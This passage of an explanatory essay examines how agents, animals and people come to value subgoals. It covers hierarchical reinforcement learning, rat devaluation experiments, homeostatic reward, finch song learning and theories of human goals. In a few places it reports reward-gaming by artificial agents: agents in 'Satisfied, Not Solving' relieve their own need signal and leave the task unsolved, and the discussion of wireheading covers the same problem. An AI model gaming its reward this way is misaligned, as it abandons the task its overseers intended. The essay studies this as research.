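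Other researchers use a language model to suggest subgoals. The system in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) does this when it has practiced all its options for a goal enough and none works well. The language model suggests a condition for the agent to achieve first, and the system adds an option that leads from that condition to the goal. *LAGO* (2026) treats language-model agents as options. Each has a description of its job, a rule for stopping and a check on whether its result is valid. A higher-level agent decides whether to reuse an existing one or create another. Sutton would probably object that such subgoals come from human knowledge in the language model's training data, while OaK is supposed to discover them from experience.

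### Useful steps without a reward for each one

OaK creates a separate problem for every feature it pursues. Two other experiments suggest that an agent can sometimes learn useful steps without such separate problems.

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one example of the situation it should bring about, such as a box with its lid on. They gave it no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. Random movement never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at any of the three arm tasks.

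The agent learns from what its own actions lead to. It turns each pair of a state and an action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and each possible future state into another list, ψ(s′). The product of the two lists is a score for how likely that future is. During training, the agent compares a state s⁺ that it really reached later in the same attempt with states from other attempts. Apart from a small correction term, it learns to increase

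log [exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(s⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(sⱼ))]

where the sum covers both s⁺ and the other states. If the real future has a score of 2 and three others have scores of 0, for example, the fraction in brackets is about 0.71. Raising the first score or lowering the others brings it closer to 1. This is *contrastive learning*. Even a failed attempt provides useful information, because the agent reached some state and can learn which actions led there. When it acts, it favors actions with a high score for the one goal it has been given.

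The arm first put the lid on the box after an average of 3,197 attempts. Moving a block to another bin took 9,329 attempts, and putting a peg into a hole took 15,895. In each task, the agent first learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and later to pick it up. It also did things that didn't obviously help, such as punching the lid to flip it over. The agent did better than a version that practiced on human-designed goals ranging from easy to hard, and better than a standard learner with frequent, hand-written rewards for progress.

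Liu and colleagues don't know why the agent explores so well. The form of the score matters, since the agent explored much less effectively when they replaced the product of two lists with a single network. When they gave an agent in a maze an impossible goal, it seemed to head toward the goal and then got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. The method also needs a goal that one observation can describe, which is easy for a lid on a box but much harder for a career as a surgeon.

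An agent can also pick up intermediate goals by watching others. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. The sequences recorded what skilled agents saw and did as they visited colored locations in a certain order. Some agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots that had to control every joint. The recordings included no rewards or labels for where an agent was heading.

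The researchers could nevertheless use probes to read an agent's current destination from the network that learned from the grid recordings. The destination helps predict the agent's next movement. They then added a second network, the *metacontroller*, which changes the activity inside the first one. It learned to apply one change for many steps and then switch to another. Each change worked like an option, such as "go to blue", and the metacontroller switched almost exactly when the recorded agents changed destination.

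The researchers then set new tasks with longer sequences in unfamiliar orders. The agent got a single reward, and only if it visited every location in the correct order. Standard reinforcement learning starts by varying individual movements, which gave the trained network about a one-in-a-million chance of success, so it learned nothing. With the metacontroller, the agent could vary the sequence of destinations. A task with four destinations and six possible colors for each has only 6⁴ = 1,296 possible sequences, while a route of 40 steps with four possible movements at each step has about 10²⁴ variations.

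Reinforcement learning over these longer behaviors reached a high success rate on both the grid and the robot. Every other method in the comparison failed to learn within a million attempts. One of them trained the two networks together, and it failed because its metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that they built these tasks out of reusable parts, which suits their method. But the result weakens the argument that top-level reward is too sparse to learn from, because an agent that has already learned useful behaviors in some other way doesn't have to learn every step from the reward.

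### When subgoals compete with the top reward

The agent that sought novelty in Montezuma's Revenge shows how an intermediate reward can interfere with the final goal. Once it had collected all the points it knew how to get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Surviving this was difficult, so successful jumps stayed rare in its experience and kept earning a novelty reward.

Points also pulled the agent away from novelty, because its total reward combined the two. The first level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for two particular doors, giving up the immediate points for opening easier ones. The novelty reward was rarely large enough to make up for those points, so the agent seldom saved the keys.

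The two-level agent and OaK keep subgoal rewards separate from the main reward. A subgoal's reward trains only the behavior for reaching that subgoal, and the main reward determines whether to use the behavior. Go-Explore partly separates them too, because it uses novelty to decide where to explore but then trains its final network on high-scoring routes. This separation makes subgoals much less likely to replace the main goal if the agent's models are accurate. If a model overestimates how much reward an option brings, the planner may choose that option until further experience corrects the model.

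Subgoals can still compete for time. While an agent practices opening every box in a building, it isn't doing anything else, and most of those boxes may be useless. In an interview with 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton said that infants move on to another problem when they stop learning from the current one. He suggested that agents could measure their own learning progress and turn it into an internal reward. Adding that internal reward to the top reward would bring back the conflict between points and novelty. Using learning progress only to choose which subtask to practice would be safer, but the agent would still need a way to decide when to stop practicing and get on with its main task.

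The subgoals of an OaK agent remain means to its top reward. If doors stopped giving points, planning would lower the value of holding a key, and the agent would stop going to get one. It would still know how to get one, because it learned the option with a bonus that doesn't depend on the current value of keys. The grid-world creatures, by contrast, kept opening empty boxes because they were born with a reward for opening them. OaK doesn't explain as easily why someone would practice the piano for years with no prospect of an audience, unless practicing brings some primitive reward of its own.

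## Animal experiments: learned rewards in rats and song practice in birds

It is hard to tell whether a pianist without an audience gets some primitive reward from playing or has come to value playing as an end. With a rat, psychologists can run a *devaluation test*, in which they make the primitive reward worthless and see what the animal will still work for.

### Working for a cue after the food has lost its appeal

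*The amygdala* describes the usual test for a conditioned reinforcer. An animal first learns that a neutral cue, such as a tone, comes before food. It then gets two new levers. One produces the tone but no food, and the other does nothing. If the animal learns to press the lever that produces the tone, the tone is a conditioned reinforcer.

The animal might still press only because it expects food to follow the tone, in which case the tone is just a means. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, dealt with this possibility by making the food unattractive before the test. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes the experiment in three steps:

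1. Rats saw a cue and then received sugar water, until they had learned that one followed the other.
2. They received the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick, so the sugar water lost its appeal.
3. They got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water.

The rats pressed the lever anyway. Rigoli concludes that they wanted the cue for itself.

The corridor agent from the first section suggests another explanation. Its estimate for a room changed only when it passed through that room and found out what came next. The rats got sick from the sugar water when the cue was absent, so they had no chance to correct their estimate of the cue. Psychologists call such a stored estimate a *cached value*. It records how good something has been, but not why. A rat that relied on cached values would press the lever even if the cue were only a means to the sugar water, because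 its estimate would be out of date.

Giving the animal more experience helps separate these explanations. When a conditioned reinforcer keeps appearing without any primary reward, animals gradually stop working for it, which psychologists call *extinction*. The corridor agent similarly gave up Room C, but the grid-world creatures born with a reward for opening boxes kept opening empty ones for 10,000 steps. By this standard, the rats' cue is more like Room C than like a box.

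However, extinction may not completely erase the value. In classical conditioning, where a cue triggers an automatic reaction such as salivation, a reaction that has disappeared can return in a different place or after some time. Rigoli notes that nobody has established whether the value of conditioned reinforcers can return in the same way.

### How a stored value could become a reward

To plan, someone who wants a snack needs to know what leads to what, for example that opening the fridge leads to chocolate. They also need a reward function, which might assign 0 to the fridge and 10 to the chocolate. Rigoli suggests that a cue that repeatedly comes before food gets a cached value, which the animal later uses as the cue's reward when it plans. This would let the animal aim for the cue without working out whether food will follow. Conditioned reinforcement may have evolved because it simplifies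 decisions in this way.

But using a value as a reward is what Marklund and colleagues call conflation, and in their three-state world it kept an agent at the means forever. Extinction partly protects animals from this, because a cue that never leads to food stops motivating them. The agent had no such protection because its reward was fixed.

An older experiment suggests that animals' reaction to a cue can depend less on the value of food when the cue is only indirectly linked to the food. Rigoli reports that in 1980 Robert Rescorla taught animals that a visual cue came before food. Rescorla then played a tone before the visual cue, without giving any food, and the animals began to react to the tone as well, an effect called *second-order conditioning*. When Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped reacting to the visual cue but kept reacting to the tone.

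Cached values alone can't explain why the visual cue lost its effect, because the animals had no new experience with it. They must have remembered that it led to food and taken into account that they no longer wanted the food. The tone had never come directly before food, and the animals apparently did not work through both links, from the tone to the visual cue and from the cue to food. In a similar experiment with electric shocks, rats lost their fear of a cue after seeing it repeatedly without a shock, but they still feared another cue that had come before it.

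Rigoli concludes that a cue paired directly with food is partly a means and partly an end, while the tone was entirely an end. But the experiments measured different things, since Parkinson's rats worked to get a cue, whereas Rescorla's animals only reacted to one. Nobody has yet tested whether an animal will press a lever for a second-order cue after the food has lost its appeal.

Cues can also become unpleasant, and the absence of something can matter as much as its presence:

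| What the cue comes before | What the cue becomes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Food | A reward | Rats press a lever to get the cue |
| An electric shock | A punishment | Rats avoid a lever that produces the cue |
| No shock, when the animal expected one | A reward | Animals prefer options that produce the cue |
| No food, when the animal expected some | A punishment | Pigeons prefer an option without the cue |

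Rigoli suggests a simpler way to describe all four cases. A cue becomes a reward if it comes with a positive prediction error, meaning that things are better than expected, and a punishment if things are worse than expected. Researchers have not shown that animals want the cue for its own sake when it signals safety from shock.

The amount of training probably matters too. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* describes an experiment in which rats pressed a lever until they had received either 120 or 360 food rewards, and some then ate until they were full. This devaluation of the food reduces pressing after short training but much less after long training, when pressing has become a habit. Rigoli expects something similar for conditioned reinforcers, but nobody has tested it.

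The biggest gap is between the lights and tones used in experiments and the goals people pursue in life. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner proposed that money and praise become especially strong reinforcers because people experience them together with many different primary rewards. Experiments have given this idea only modest support. Rigoli also suggests how someone could come to value an abstraction such as respecting tradition. A person who has won approval by attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might infer what these have in common and start to pursue it. Rigoli presents this as speculation because all the evidence on conditioned reinforcement concerns concrete cues.

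### A hated cue that became attractive at once

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reported a change in value that no stored estimate could produce. The researchers fitted each of 12 rats with a tube that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. When a metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, the rats got a solution about three times as salty as seawater. Another lever came before sugar water, and a third came before nothing. The rats soon turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

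After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a condition these rats had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed it and nibbled it. They also pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and ignored the third. Once the rats' sodium returned to normal, the salt lever became partly repulsive again, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

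Every experience with the salt lever had been unpleasant, so its cached value could only be negative. The rats had never tasted the solution while short of sodium, so no prediction error could have corrected that value. They must have remembered that the lever signaled a salty taste, which was now attractive because they needed sodium. The cue's value changed as soon as the primitive reward did, as one would expect if the cue were valued as a means to that reward.

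Rats don't always adjust so quickly. In a 1992 experiment that Rigoli describes, Bernard Balleine taught hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. As long as the lever gave no food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after the lever gave food again and they learned what it was like to eat it while full. Robinson and Berridge mention similar cases in which rats did not choose the action that would get them salt until they had tasted it in their new condition. They think the rats in their own experiment adjusted quickly because of a distinctive cue, such as the lever. Apparently, a rat's attraction to a cue can change with its current needs while its choice of action still depends on how much it valued the reward before.

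### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a theory in which reward itself depends on the body's condition. Quantities such as temperature and blood sugar each have a *set point*, or ideal level. The *drive*, D, measures how far the body is from its set points. The reward for eating, drinking or getting warm is the amount by which the drive falls:

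r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the current state of the body, and K is the change that the food, drink or warmth produces.

Suppose that only energy matters, its set point is 100, and the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Food worth 20 units takes an animal from 60 to 80. The drive falls from 40² = 1,600 to 20² = 400, so the reward is 1,200. If the animal starts at 90, the same food takes it to 110, which is just as far from the set point, so the reward is 0.

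| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The general formula combines several needs:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the level of one quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m determine how the needs interact. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need still gives the squared distance. But if the animal at 60 is also 40 units short of water, the reward for the same food falls from 1,200 to about 613. This fits evidence that one strong need makes animals less interested in satisfying another, for example that hunger suppresses sexual behavior.

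Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an animal discounts the future, maximizing these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping, and the total depends only on the starting and final states. Starving for a month and then recovering would then earn the same total reward as eating well throughout.

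An animal can't wait for digestion to find out how much a meal has helped, so in this theory it estimates the effect from taste. This explains why thirsty animals learn to work for water in the mouth but not for water that goes directly into the stomach. It also explains the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it contained energy. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food, which the animal gets whether or not it needs the food. With a bonus of 500, the food in the table would still give a reward of 100 to an animal already at its set point.

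Strong salt takes a rat with normal sodium levels far past its set point, but it brings a depleted rat closer to it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses the theory to model how the taste of salt and the need for it combine. However, the theory explains the rats' immediate attraction to the lever only if they predict the taste and then work out its reward from their current condition. Keramati and Gutkin include a version of the theory in which animals plan this way. If the rats had only stored the values of cues, they would have stayed away from the lever until they had tasted the salt again.

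Robinson and Berridge prefer a formula that adds log κ to the cue's stored value, where κ depends on the current state of the brain. κ is 1 in the state in which the animal learned about the cue, so the value stays the same. A stored value of −2 becomes positive once κ exceeds about 7.4. Keramati and Gutkin object that the theory behind this formula can't explain how animals prepare for a need that has not arisen yet. In one experiment, animals got a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days they learned to counteract the cooling. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Their temperature was normal when the cue appeared, so no current need could have triggered the response.

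The set points described so far are all for the body. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn set points for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status. If so, getting closer to becoming a surgeon could be rewarding in itself, as eating is for a hungry animal. The proposal still has to explain how someone acquires one set point rather than another.

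### Practicing a song

Young male zebra finches practice singing for weeks without getting food or water for it. They memorize an adult tutor's song, usually by 35 days of age, and then practice until their own song settles at about 90 days. The neuroscientist Vikram Gadagkar, quoted in Simons Foundation (2023), recalls that researchers said the birds learned by trial and error but didn't know where the error signal was.

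Gadagkar and colleagues had found a likely signal in adult birds by distorting what the birds heard as they sang. Dopamine neurons became less active after distorted syllables and more active after undistorted ones. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, then followed six young males from day 61 to day 100. They measured dopamine in Area X, a brain region involved in singing, and how close each attempt at 25 different syllables came to the bird's eventual adult version.

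Dopamine depended on how an attempt compared with the average of the bird's previous 11 attempts. An attempt 5 units away from the adult version would be a success for a bird whose recent attempts averaged 8 units away, but a setback for one whose attempts averaged 3. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. A prediction error should depend on recent performance in this way, whereas a simple measure of distance would not. Over the next several hundred attempts, the song tended to move toward the versions that had come with more dopamine.

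Kasdin and colleagues did not change the birds' dopamine, and they say that experiments that do are still needed to show that dopamine causes the learning. A team at Duke University came closer to showing this in the same year, when it found that young birds need dopamine signaling to learn their song. The team also saw a large release of dopamine when a bird began to sing, Nautilus reports. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (2026), Xiao and Roberts suppressed dopamine in adult birds at the start of a song sequence, and the song gradually deteriorated. They also found that bursts of dopamine shifted toward the start of the sequence as the song matured. In the corridor, value similarly spread from the goal back to the first room.

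Researchers still dispute whether dopamine signals a prediction error. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, argue that dopamine may regulate how an animal performs its movements rather than what it learns. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that the experiment by Campbell and colleagues, described in the first section, supports the prediction-error account. In the finches, adjusting for the loudness of each syllable did not significantly change the results, so vigorous singing alone is unlikely to explain them.

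The reward for singing well can't be a fixed signal such as sweetness, because different tutors have different songs. In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) modeled how a bird could produce this reward for itself. While the young bird listens to its tutor, a circuit in the model learns to cancel the sound of the song. Later, correct notes produce little activity in the circuit and wrong notes produce more, so the activity measures the error. A simple agent trained with this signal learned to copy the songs of real adult finches.

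If real birds work like this, their genes specify how to form the goal but not which song to aim for. Singing well would then be a goal in itself from the first day of practice, unlike a conditioned reinforcer, which gets its value from another reward, such as food.

### One reward for singing and feeding

A young finch also has to decide when to practice and when to look for food. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, uses this choice to argue against the proposal by Silver and colleagues that a single reward could produce all of an animal's abilities. Byrnes imagines having to design a bird's brain that already contains a mechanism for judging songs, and considers several rewards:

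- *Reward good singing.* The bird can learn the right notes, but a beginner gets little reward for practicing and may go looking for food instead.
- *Reward practice more when the singing is worse.* The beginner now practices, but it earns more for wrong notes than for right ones.
- *Reward improvement.* A bird that improves slowly gets little reward, although it needs to keep practicing.
- *Reward the wish to sing well.* Most birds probably can't have such a complicated thought, and genes would have no easy way to identify it in the brain.

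Byrnes's solution is to use two signals. The part of the brain that controls the notes gets more reward for better singing. The part that decides what to do next gets more reward for practicing when the singing is bad. Byrnes credits this idea to a 2011 article by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes proposes more generally that different circuits in the brain receive different dopamine signals.

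A bird that looked far enough ahead might need only the first reward, because practicing now would lead to better songs later. But the song takes about 50 days to mature. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward 50 days away keeps about 61% of its value, while with a factor of 0.9 it keeps only 0.5%. The bird would also have to know that practice improves its song before it had ever seen this happen.

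Combining Byrnes's two signals into one number doesn't help either, because if the total reward for practice is higher when the bird sings badly, a bird that looks ahead has a reason never to improve. Marklund and colleagues' imagined therapist had a similar reason not to cure patients. Keeping the signals separate avoids this problem, because the part that learns the notes never gets the extra reward for practicing.

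The finch experiments support only half of this solution. The dopamine that Kasdin and colleagues measured in Area X is consistent with a signal that trains the notes, but they did not investigate what makes a bird start practicing instead of feeding.

Byrnes gives another reason for separate signals. Suppose a camper hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running toward him. If the bad experience changed his whole brain to make such experiences less likely, he might sensibly avoid camping in the outback, but he might also learn to keep his eyes closed or stop recognizing spiders. Byrnes therefore thinks that basic perception learns by predicting what the senses will detect next, without any influence from reward.

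Byrnes also criticizes Silver and colleagues for not separating what an animal learns during its life from what evolution achieved over generations. If evolution counts as maximizing a reward, reward has obviously been enough to produce intelligence. Byrnes disputes only the claim about learning within a lifetime, and acknowledges that Silver and colleagues might call a brain with several training signals a more sophisticated reinforcement learner. The dispute would then be mostly about terminology, but a designer would still have to decide which signal should train each part of the agent.

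## People who find arbitrary goals rewarding

A rat will work for a tone only after experiencing it together with food, but people can learn from an outcome that has never come with any reward, as long as someone has told them to aim for it. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, using abstract patterns called fractals. Participants learned which choices were good from points in one condition and from fractals the researchers had labeled as goals in the other. They saw each goal fractal only once, so it could not become a conditioned reinforcer.

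People learned from the fractals, although less effectively than from points. The published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, also reports that brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine circuits. An early draft, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reports that people who did well on a separate test of executive function (the ability to keep a task in mind and control one's thinking) learned better from goals. During this learning, activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, correlated more strongly with activity in reward-sensitive regions deeper in the brain. The researchers propose that the prefrontal cortex prepares those regions to respond to the goal, though a correlation can't show which region influenced the other.

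### How a picture becomes a reward

*Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* (Molinaro and Collins) investigated why people learn less well from goals than from points. Students saw six pictures, such as vegetables or famous monuments, and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. In some blocks, the correct key produced "+1" and a wrong key produced "+0". In others, the correct key produced a goal fractal and a wrong key produced a non-goal fractal.

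| Experiment | People | Goal fractal | Correct with points | Correct with goal fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | New on every trial | 79% | 65% |
| 2 | 93 | Always the same | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would give 33%. Participants made very few mistakes when pressing a separate key to "collect" each point or goal fractal, so failing to recognize the goal explains little of the difference. The gap shrank when the goal stayed the same, probably because people no longer had to keep a new goal in mind while learning the keys. The remaining gap may be because goal fractals felt less rewarding than points. In the second experiment, people rated how rewarding it felt to get a goal fractal at 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for points. They liked the two fractals about equally at the start, but by the end they liked the goal fractal more, rating it 0.65 points higher.

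*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) offers an explanation for why consistent goals are easier. People first hold a goal in *working memory*, which can hold only a few things at once and which they also need for learning the keys. With experience, they reduce the goal to a simple rule, such as "purple is good", which they can keep in long-term memory and apply with little effort.

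In one experiment, 54 people worked with one to four pairs of fractals per block. People learned worse when there were more pairs, even though the screen showed the current goal on every trial. Another experiment, with 51 people, used figures that differed in shape, color and whether they were filled. In some blocks, a single feature identified the goals (for example, every filled figure was a goal). In others, people had to consider all three features. Both kinds of block had the same number of goals, which appeared equally often, but people learned better when a simple rule was enough.

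People also tended to learn better in conditions where they collected goals faster, as one would expect if a stored rule frees up working memory. But Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that better learning could instead be the cause of faster collection, since someone who is learning well has more reason to expect a goal image and be ready for it.

Such a rule can also replace the goal it stands for. If every goal someone has seen was purple, the rule "purple is good" works until they meet something purple that isn't a goal. The CoinRun agent's tendency to run right failed in the same way. Molinaro and Collins compare this to "value capture", in which people start to pursue a simple measure at the expense of the richer values behind it.

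These experiments show that people can change what counts as a reward within seconds, but they don't show that the new reward is valued for its own sake. Seeing a goal fractal also meant that a participant had pressed the correct key, and a student who wanted to do well or please the experimenter would care about that. The fractal would then be a means, like the tone that signals food to a rat. To find out, researchers would need something like the devaluation test for rats. They would remove every other reason to do well and see whether people still worked for the fractal.

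Brain signals are also hard to interpret, because reaching a goal and getting something pleasant usually go together. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option instead of the best. People's choices and brain activity depended mainly on how well an option fit the current instruction. The researchers also found separate signals for how rewarding an option was, so the brain apparently tracks both.

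### Innate signals or current goals

*Evidentialism about Reward* (Paul de Font-Reaulx, 2026) distinguishes two common views of what reward is in people. *Nativism* identifies it with innate signals triggered by things like high-calorie food, sex and injury. Money and points would then be rewarding only because they predict those signals. On the *goal-based view*, reward is achieving whatever a person currently wants for its own sake, such as fairness or their children's well-being.

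Juechems and Summerfield defend a version of the goal-based view in which set points are learned. Like Singh and colleagues, they stress that the brain has to turn what it senses into reward, and add that the result depends on more than bodily needs. A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and much less to a vegetarian. Molinaro and Collins (2023) give a similar account in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, noting that runners' satisfaction with a marathon depends on the time they were aiming for. If this view is right, people give themselves something like a top-level reward.

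One objection to nativism is that it makes every pursuit a means to innate rewards. Science and love would matter to people only because they lead to food, sex or the absence of pain. Samuel Gershman's *Subjective functions* (2025) gives a stranger example, Bruce Masters, who set a record in 2014 for visiting 46,495 pubs. This view of people's pursuits may be depressing, but it could still be true. Nativists can also add curiosity or approval to the list of innate rewards. This makes their view more plausible but harder to refute, because almost any pursuit brings some novelty or approval.

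The other objection concerns wireheading. If reward is the signal itself and people want as much of it as possible, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal. De Font-Reaulx argues that people regard even mild versions of this, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem they can resist after some thought. But some people do organize their lives around such a signal. Gershman cites a 1985 study in which daily heroin users consumed about $36 worth of heroin a day and paid for it through organized work, often in the drug trade. Turner's distinction between what trains an agent and what the agent wants also helps the nativist, because innate signals could shape people's desires without being what people desire. Nativism would then explain how people learn but not what they are trying to achieve.

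The goal-based view has trouble explaining where goals come from. Learning a new goal seems to require a standard for judging whether it is good, but on this view goals are that standard. Molinaro and Collins treat choosing a goal as a decision based on value. For example, someone may decide to become a doctor partly for the salary and the comforts it can buy. This is plausible, but it makes the goal depend on earlier rewards, and Molinaro and Collins admit that the theory "can become somewhat circular". They suggest that this circularity might help explain habits and addiction. But newborns have no career goals, so innate signals are an obvious place for the process to start.

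De Font-Reaulx adds that an infant can learn from the reward of sugar without understanding anything about food, whereas a mathematical proof is rewarding only to someone who can recognize it as a proof.

Set points do not prevent wireheading either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that got a capped reward for relieving a need. In both tasks, they learned to relieve the need themselves and left the task unsolved, although solving it was the best policy. They did worse than agents without the extra signal. A modest penalty for resetting the need was enough to make them solve the task. A person who can choose their own goals has an even easier shortcut, because they could make sitting in a chair their goal and achieve it all day.

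### Reward signals as evidence

In the usual theory, reward both corrects the agent's estimates of value and is what the agent is trying to get. To correct the estimates, it needs to be simple enough to be innate, but to be the agent's goal, it needs to be something that people could plausibly spend their lives pursuing. De Font-Reaulx's proposal, *evidentialism*, is that different things fill these two roles in people. Innate reward signals correct the estimates, but the estimates are about a hidden quantity that de Font-Reaulx calls *basic value*.

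In vision, the brain uses the signal that light from an object produces in the retina to estimate how far away the object is. The estimate is about the distance, not the retina. In the same way, sweetness would be evidence of how good it is to eat something.

Formally, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value of each outcome. The agent has a belief b(θ) about how likely each possible θ is, and it updates this belief after every observation o:

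b(θ | o) ∝ P(o | θ) b(θ)

In De Font-Reaulx's example, a person wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and then wants it less. Suppose the person thinks the doughnut is equally likely to be good for them, with a basic value of 10, or bad for them, with a basic value of −10. They believe that 80% of good foods and 20% of bad ones taste sweet, and that 10% of good foods and 60% of bad ones have that many calories.

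| What the person has learned | Probability that the doughnut is good | Estimated basic value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0 |
| It tastes sweet | 80% | 6 |
| It also has 600 calories | 40% | −2 |

Reading the number on the label changes the estimate without any new reward signal or bad experience. Robinson and Berridge's rats also changed their response to a cue without new experience of the salt, but a new bodily need caused that change.

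Evidentialism also explains why someone might refuse to wirehead. Suppose a pill makes everything taste sweet. A person who knows this expects a sweet taste whether the food is good or bad, so the taste leaves the probability that the food is good at 50%. De Font-Reaulx compares this to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it works.

This protection depends on knowing about the pill and reasoning correctly. De Font-Reaulx notes that ordinary temporal-difference learning can also find the right values if the reward signals are correct on average. It fails if basic value is about healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Such a learner would also treat the sweetness from the pill as a genuine reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed artificial agents that use reward to learn what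 is valuable. They also restricted the agents' actions, which removed the incentive to wirehead. The restriction depends on the agent's own beliefs, so a designer doesn't have to list every forbidden action.

It is less clear what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as the quantity that determines how strongly a person is motivated. An imaginary man named Kurt might spend his life trying to be holy, and that aim would explain his behavior even if holiness didn't exist. But a signal can be misleading only if there is something it could misrepresent, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of basic value accurate.

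The doughnut calculation also started with beliefs about sugar and calories. If those beliefs came from earlier reward signals, it is hard to see how they could give the person a reason to distrust sweetness. If they are innate or came from other people, we still need to explain why the person treats them as relevant to what is worth wanting. Evidentialism therefore has its own version of the problem of where goals come from.

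This account gives an unusual answer to the question of ends and means. A surgeon's ambition would be an estimate that this career has high basic value, and new evidence could change that estimate. The ambition would be neither a means to food nor an end that had somehow replaced food.

### Choosing goals that will go better than expected

Gershman tries to explain how people select their goals in the first place. He imagines an agent that can choose any state g as its goal, which then gives a reward of 1 while every other state gives 0. The rule for choosing among goals is a *subjective function*, because it depends on the agent's own knowledge. Gershman's main candidate is the *expected prediction error*:

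U_g(s) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Each δ is an ordinary prediction error, computed from the reward for this goal and from V̂_g, the agent's current estimate of the value of pursuing it. If this estimate stays fixed while the agent adds up the errors, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did in potential-based reward shaping. This leaves

U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

where V_g is the return that the agent will really get. An agent with this rule is attracted to goals that will go better than it expects. Suppose a pianist is choosing among three pieces:

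| Piece | Value with practice (V) | Current estimate (V̂) | Expected prediction error (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Within reach | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the pianist chose by value alone, they would play the mastered piece forever. If they choose by expected prediction error instead, they practice the second piece. As they improve, their estimate rises toward 0.7 and the piece attracts them less, so they move on. This could explain why someone practices for years without an audience. It also avoids the problem of the agent that stayed on the top rung of the ladder, because a goal stops attracting the agent once it no longer surprises them.

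People do sometimes return to old favorites. Gershman allows for this with a mixture of value and expected prediction error:

αV_g(s) + (1 − α)U_g(s) = V_g(s) − (1 − α)V̂_g(s)

With α at 0.2, the first piece, which the pianist has already mastered, starts with a score of 0.18, and the second starts with 0.54. Once the pianist has learned the second piece too, its score drops to 0.14, and the more valuable first piece has the higher score.

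Choosing easy goals, such as sitting in a chair, no longer helps the agent, since it would soon expect to succeed at them. The agent might instead try to keep its expectations low by learning slowly, so that it is always pleasantly surprised, but Gershman replies that this would make it worse at getting value.

Some experiments fit the idea well. When researchers asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach. Children invited to play a game to get the pencil preferred one they had to jump for. Gershman suggests that jumping teaches children more about what they can do. Other studies found that people prefer tasks in which they are improving, and that momentary happiness in a gambling task depended strongly on recent prediction errors. Masters's pub visits fit less well, because there were probably few surprises left after the first few thousand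 pubs.

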